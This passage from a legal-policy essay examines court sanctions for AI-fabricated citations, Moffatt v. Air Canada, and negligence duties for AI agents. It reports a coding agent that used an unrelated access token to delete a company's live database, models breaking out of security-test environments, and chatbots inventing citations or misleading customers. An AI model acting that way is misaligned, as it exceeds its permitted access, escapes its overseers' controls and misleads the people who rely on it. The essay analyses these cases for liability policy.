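The rate did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented citations about five times as often as the best earlier version. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to verify. But the newest model in the test dates from late 2025, so the results are weak evidence about what lawyers use now. They also cover ordinary chatbots, not specialised legal research products. Chatbots do seem to be the main source of invented material, since AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed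 such material had most often used them.

AI can also help with the checking. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts, most of them from appeal briefs written before chatbots were common, and planted errors in many of them. GPT-5, working through legal databases step by step, found 84% of the errors, but only about 40% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Claude Code, an AI agent running the newer Opus 4.8 model, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors.

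Most of the systems found at least 80% of the cases that did not exist or had the wrong name. They were worst at catching wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official pagination. The weaker systems also treated cases they could not find as fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the 132 genuine citations not found on CourtListener, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. False alarms would probably be a bigger share of the flags in real briefs, because most of them contain far fewer errors than the test did.

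Checking whether a case supports a point is harder, but it is quickly getting cheaper. In October 2026 Demir gave ten inexpensive models passages from court opinions and asked them to pick the correct description of a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, none of the descriptions was correct. Six ordinary language models still picked one between 38% and 86% of the time. The most cautious model, Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, did so 30% of the time, but it also declined to choose in 26% of the passages that did have a correct answer. Models of this kind cost less than six cents per thousand questions.

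A lawyer can't yet rely on such tools alone. Suppose a checker finds 80% of the fakes in the original example. The chance that the brief still contains one drops from 33% to about 8%. The expected penalty for skipping the manual check is then about $310, so a lawyer who considered only the fines would skip it. But the expected harm to others is still about $770, which is more than the check costs, so by Hand's formula a reasonable lawyer would still look up the cases herself.

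Courts could run the same tools on every filing they receive, which would raise the chance of discovery, perhaps to nearly 100% for citations to cases that don't exist. In the example, the expected penalty would rise to about $1,660 under the objective test but only to $166 under the bad-faith test, because the judge would have to excuse most of the people caught.

### What the case counts show

By late November, Damien Charlotin had counted 2,334 court decisions worldwide involving invented material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He had logged 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. The 19% fall from the first quarter to the third is better evidence of a decline than the 117 he had found from the fourth, because that quarter was little more than half over and recent decisions take time to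 find.

Demir and Liu and colleagues both describe the problem as still growing. They may be right about the longer period, since 2026 already accounts for about 1,390 of Charlotin's cases, more than all earlier years combined. But the chart that Liu and colleagues use shows a running total, which can't go down. Charlotin's quarterly figures are a better guide to the recent direction.

Counts like these depend on how many people use AI, how often it errs, how many users check its output, how many fakes somebody notices and how many judges write about them. The definition of a case also varies. The British tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

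The rise up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence that sanctions failed. The decline in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Better models and tools may explain most of it, as Charlotin thinks, but fear of sanctions may have helped too. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

Cases of lawyers who repeat the mistake show in more detail how sanctions work, but they cover only a few people. Raja Rajan, the lawyer in *Bunce*, was fined in a circuit that uses the objective test and then repeated the mistake, so the test does not guarantee that even a lawyer already sanctioned under it will check. In June 2026 Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, described lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

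Other cases involve repeated errors but are weaker evidence about deterrence. The lawyer in *HoosierVac*, an Indiana case, filed briefs with invented citations on three occasions and was fined $6,000. The court said that penalties on other lawyers had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent", the same weak inference that Manasco drew in *Johnson*. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado judge found nearly 30 defective citations in a single brief and fined two lawyers a total of $6,000. So many errors in one brief suggest that nobody checked it, but they aren't evidence that an earlier punishment had failed.

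To learn how well sanctions work on the lawyers who receive them, a researcher would have to check the later briefs of all of those lawyers, not only the ones who reoffended.

### Comparing the circuits

If the objective test makes lawyers check more, briefs in Louisiana or Pennsylvania should contain fewer fakes than similar briefs in New York. No study has measured that. The nearest substitute is the list of 50 federal cases that Rodriguez compiled, in which judges considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers on their own initiative. Sorting those cases by circuit gives this result:

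| Test when the judge acts alone | Cases | Judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions | Median fine, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective bad faith (Second Circuit) | 8 | 6 (75%) | $1,000 |
| "Akin to contempt" (Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh) | 18 | 14 (78%) | $1,500 |
| Other circuits, mostly objective | 24 | 23 (96%) | $3,000 |

The pattern is consistent with the bad-faith test protecting some careless lawyers, but it rests on very few cases. The Second Circuit and the circuits in the last row together had only three cases without sanctions. If those three had been scattered at random among the 32 cases, at least two would have landed in the Second Circuit about 15% of the time. In the middle row, courts used other powers to punish two of the four lawyers or teams who avoided Rule 11 sanctions, including the three lawyers in *Johnson*.

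The invented example assumed that judges find bad faith one time in ten, which may be too low, judging by the table. Judges in the Second Circuit imposed sanctions in six of eight cases. If a careless lawyer there really faced a 75% chance of sanctions, the expected penalty would be about $1,000, and checking would pay in New York too.

The true figure is probably lower. A New York judge who thinks a lawyer was merely careless may see no point in starting proceedings, and the list leaves out cases that ended in a warning. So the eight cases are probably ones where bad faith looked plausible from the start. Some New York judges also treat carelessness itself as bad faith, which narrows the practical difference between the tests.

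A more basic flaw is that the comparison measures sanctions rather than checking. A circuit could have few sanctions because its lawyers check everything or because its judges are lenient. The circuits also differ in how much their lawyers use AI, what kinds of cases they hear and how hard their judges look for fakes. The larger fines in the last row may reflect worse conduct. Lawyers everywhere read the same news about *Mata*, answer to state disciplinary bodies and often practise in several circuits, so a difference in the federal standard may have little effect on them.

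A researcher could now run a better study by taking random samples of briefs from federal courts in New York and New Jersey, which are in different circuits but share many law firms. An automatic checker could pick out doubtful citations for a person to confirm, so the study would count fakes that nobody had noticed as well as the famous ones. If the rulemakers adopt the objective test for the whole country, the standard would change in New York but not in New Jersey. If New York's rate of fakes then fell more than New Jersey's, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in the case counts.

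## Moffatt v. Air Canada: reasonable care when AI acts outside court filings

Rule 11 covers only a small part of the work that people now hand to AI. When a chatbot misleads a customer or a coding agent deletes a company's data, nobody has certified anything to a judge, and the injured person usually has to rely on general negligence law. Negligence law already uses an objective test, but that test is harder to apply when the work to check is a long series of actions instead of a list of citations.

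### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree.

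Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given out wrong information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website.

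Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct page did not save the airline, since customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another and should not have to double-check. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages. (Two of his sums are out by $10, both in the airline's favour. On his own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

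Nobody asked what Air Canada had intended. Under a bad-faith test Moffatt would probably have received nothing, because no evidence showed that anyone at the airline knew about the wrong answer when Moffatt bought the tickets. But Rivers also applied reasonable care more strictly than the term suggests. He did not describe what a careful airline would have done, and because Air Canada told him nothing about how its chatbot worked, he inferred carelessness largely from the error itself. That inference is fair on these facts, since an employee could have typed in the same question and compared the answer with the policy. But a tribunal that drew it from every chatbot error, however obscure, would in effect be imposing strict liability.

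### Google, OpenAI and a shopping agent

Since *Moffatt*, courts and regulators have made other businesses pay for their chatbots' mistakes, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). In May 2026, a regional court in Munich reached a similar result, treating the AI summaries in Google's search results as Google's own content and holding the company directly liable (LG München I, 2026). One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The court rejected several defenses, including one that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, that "users can check for themselves". Google said in a statement published in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that the summaries reflect information already on the web. The order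 was an interim injunction, which German courts can grant without finding that the company was careless, so the ruling differs considerably from a negligence case.

An American court was more lenient. Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and partly because Walters had not shown that it was careless.

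*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Perplexity makes a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for moving around the site. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August.

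The appeals judges held that the shopper, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling is preliminary, and FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

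According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one of the judges had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The question also matters outside shopping. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes two incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. Most commentators doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had violated the hacking law, partly because no human had decided to break in.

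A negligence test could still apply to these companies, and it would treat their cases differently. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error let the models reach real systems. Someone could have tested the connection first. OpenAI's model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which is harder to guard against, although a company that tests its models' hacking skills should expect them to attempt to escape.

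### The argument that AI has no intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, argue that the gap in the hacking law is a general problem. If liability depends on intention and software has none, a company could reduce its liability by replacing employees with software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose treating AI systems as agents that create risks without intending anything, and holding the people behind them responsible for those risks.

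The law already has two ways of doing this. It can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against a standard such as reasonable care. Where the law normally requires proof that a person acted knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of financial advisers who owe their clients the highest care, using AI would not lower the standard.

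They also explain why subjective tests exist. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats understood that he was frightening someone, because people who fear punishment may stop saying things they are entitled to say. That concern does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

This answer works well when nobody looked at the output before it did harm, as with Air Canada's chatbot. It works less well against Newman's opinion in *Pennie*, because the person facing the penalty there was a human who could fear it. Ayres and Balkin accept that a human who prompts an AI system and publishes the result has intentions, and they apply ordinary defamation law to that person, with a duty to take reasonable steps to verify. David Schwartz, in *Cohen*, likewise had beliefs that a judge could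 examine. The case for holding him to an objective standard depends more on how easily he could have looked up the citations than on what AI systems lack.

Gervais and Nay (2026) doubt that AI systems are so different. In *The Phantom Agent*, they cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept to a goal and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional. In practice, they disagree less than it seems with Ayres and Balkin, who would also ascribe intentions to programs where necessary. Neither pair needs to make the AI system a legal person. Whether the law treats an AI system's conduct as intentional makes no difference to a claim like Moffatt's, which depends on whether Air Canada took reasonable care.

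### Errors that a careful person cannot see

A more serious difficulty is that negligence law never demands the impossible. Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that a person who relies on AI may be unable to foresee or catch its mistakes, and that people injured by those mistakes will then regularly lose in court.

Selbst separates tools that copy a human ability from tools that find patterns humans can't. A vision system that mistakes a bus for open road makes an error any driver can see. But when a medical system recommends an unusual treatment based on patterns in thousands of records, the doctor can't tell whether the recommendation is brilliant or wrong, because the system is meant to go beyond what the doctor knows. Even a bad outcome may not settle the question, since the patient might have done worse on the usual treatment.

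Selbst argues that if it was reasonable to adopt the system, it can't later be unreasonable to miss an error that no human could detect. A court must then either make the doctor pay for every such error, which is strict liability, or leave the patient without compensation.

Some systems can show users enough to help them judge the output. Researchers built a readable model of pneumonia risk and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, probably because those patients got help sooner, but a doctor would know not to send them home on that basis. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctor would have had no idea how to interpret the link.

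People also have limited attention. Doctors who receive too many automated warnings start to ignore them. Drivers of partly automated cars are bad at watching a road for hours and then taking over in an instant. Selbst uses the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for a system they could not really control. The safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 faced a criminal charge.

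A fake citation is a predictable kind of harm, so Selbst's argument does little to excuse careless lawyers. The argument poses a much bigger problem for AI agents, as Selbst partly anticipated. In 2020 most AI tools had one purpose, so the *kind* of harm they could do was predictable, but Selbst noted that this might change if the tools became more autonomous and took on more functions.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, worries that developers will now call a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new. He thinks this reasoning misplaces responsibility. He wants courts to recognise a duty of care in clear categories of cases, and to consider the detailed facts only when deciding whether the defendant breached it and how far liability should extend. This approach covers familiar harms that arise in unexpected ways, though it doesn't help Selbst's doctor, who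 knows that some recommendations will be wrong but not which ones.

### What citations have that agents lack

Four features make it practical to require lawyers to check their citations. Agents that write software or make purchases have them only in part.

| Feature | Citations in a brief | Agent that writes software | Agent that makes purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person answers for the result | The lawyer who signs | Whoever approves the change, if anyone does | The account holder |
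| A check is cheap and conclusive | Looking up the case | Tests find some faults but can't rule out others | Easy for price and quantity, hard for "best value" |
| Someone else has a reason to look | The opposing lawyer | Colleagues, if they have time | The buyer, often after paying |
| There is a pause before any harm | Filing | Release, unless the agent can reach live systems earlier | Checkout, if the agent stops there |

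An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how all four can fail together. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a coding agent was working in a test environment there in April 2026 when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live customer-facing database.

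No one had approved the deletion. Responsibility could plausibly fall on the developer who started the task, the company that left the token in the file, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, or Anthropic, whose model the tool ran on. Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that in such cases the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Sometimes it's hard to find any responsible person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that older nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. Some AI agents have no one in that role. The simplest remedy is to require a named person responsible for every agent before it starts work, much as Rule 11(a) requires a signature.

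A shopping agent can usually be traced to a person, because somebody owns the account, but the record may be incomplete. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). If a shopper asked for one printer and received three, the bank can't tell whether the agent or the shopper made the mistake. The seller has little reason to query the order.

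Software is harder to check than shopping. A program can pass every test its developers thought of and still contain a security flaw. The outsiders with the strongest reason to look for one are attackers, who won't report it. At PocketOS, even a perfect review of the finished code couldn't have prevented the damage, because it happened during the work.

### What a reasonable inquiry could cover

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps to finish a job and each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Reading every step at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours, which defeats the purpose of using the agent. Asking a person to approve each step is no better, because after a few hundred harmless requests they will click "yes" without reading. They would then take the blame for harm they had little control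 over, which Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone".

A duty to review everything would therefore either amount to a ban on using the agent or lead people to pretend they had complied. It is better to ask what the delegator did before the agent started, and Selbst's argument is useful here. If nobody can catch the errors one by one, whether the arrangement is reasonable depends on the decision to use AI for that task with those powers. The duty should fall mainly on whoever made that decision, much as the fines in *Lexos* fell on the senior lawyers and not on the associate.

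The first question is whether it was reasonable to delegate the task to AI. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane (2026) suggests that courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the particular use, and whether a human can override it. An agent that drafts code for later review easily passes this test, but one that adjusts a hospital's drug doses overnight fails unless there is strong evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

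Limits on access matter more than review, because they work even when nobody can predict the error. PocketOS could not have known which step would go wrong, but it could have kept the token where the agent could not read it, used one without the power to delete, and stored a backup somewhere the token did not reach. A shopper who gives an agent a card with a $100 limit can lose at most $100 on that card. If only five of the 1,000 steps spend money or delete something, a person can check those five carefully before approving them. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent, so Hand's formula would usually require them.

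Reading a random sample of steps is a good way to learn whether the agent is fit for the task. If 300 randomly chosen steps contain no serious error, the delegator can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. Sampling is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster, because someone who reads 50 of the 1,000 steps at random has only a 5% chance of seeing the one that matters. The sample should also include extra steps from unusual parts of the job. Restrepo and colleagues' simplified model suggests that fabrication is most likely on novel or unsettled questions, which may be rare in a random sample.

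Records let people prove that they took the other precautions. A log should show what the person asked for, what powers the agent had, what it did and who approved the risky steps. Such a log would answer the bank's question about the three printers and protect careful people from being judged in hindsight. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their controls because jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. That is a consultant's opinion, but Air Canada's experience supports it, because the airline gave Rivers nothing to weigh against the error.

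Agents will still harm some people even when their users did everything that could reasonably be asked. Under negligence law those people get no compensation, which is what worried Selbst, and keeping better records wouldn't change that. For agents that deal with the public, strict liability backed by insurance may be fairer, because the business chose the agent and profits from it, while the customer usually can't inspect it. The drawback is that a careful business would pay as much per accident as a careless one, though it should have fewer accidents.

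### Where intent should still count

A person who tells an agent to send false invoices has committed fraud. The agent's lack of intent is no defense, because the person had the intent. Ayres and Balkin take the same view of someone who prompts an AI to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims are true. They would treat that as actual malice, the knowing or reckless falsehood that American law requires in such cases. Intent can also justify a higher penalty. Under American copyright law, someone can be liable for infringing unintentionally, but wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work.

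Criminal punishment should normally require intent too. The Ninth Circuit was concerned that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for letting an agent shop for them. It can be fair to make people pay for damage caused by their carelessness, but someone who asked an agent to buy toilet paper without knowing that the store objected to agents should not risk a criminal record.

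A business that learns its AI agent is misleading people and keeps using it falls between carelessness and fraud. A firm might give a sales agent a target, suspect from complaints that it is inventing discounts, and stop reading its conversations. Courts could treat that as conscious avoidance. In February 2023, Air Canada's representative told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If the airline had then left the answer unchanged, the next customer misled by it could have accused the airline of more than carelessness.
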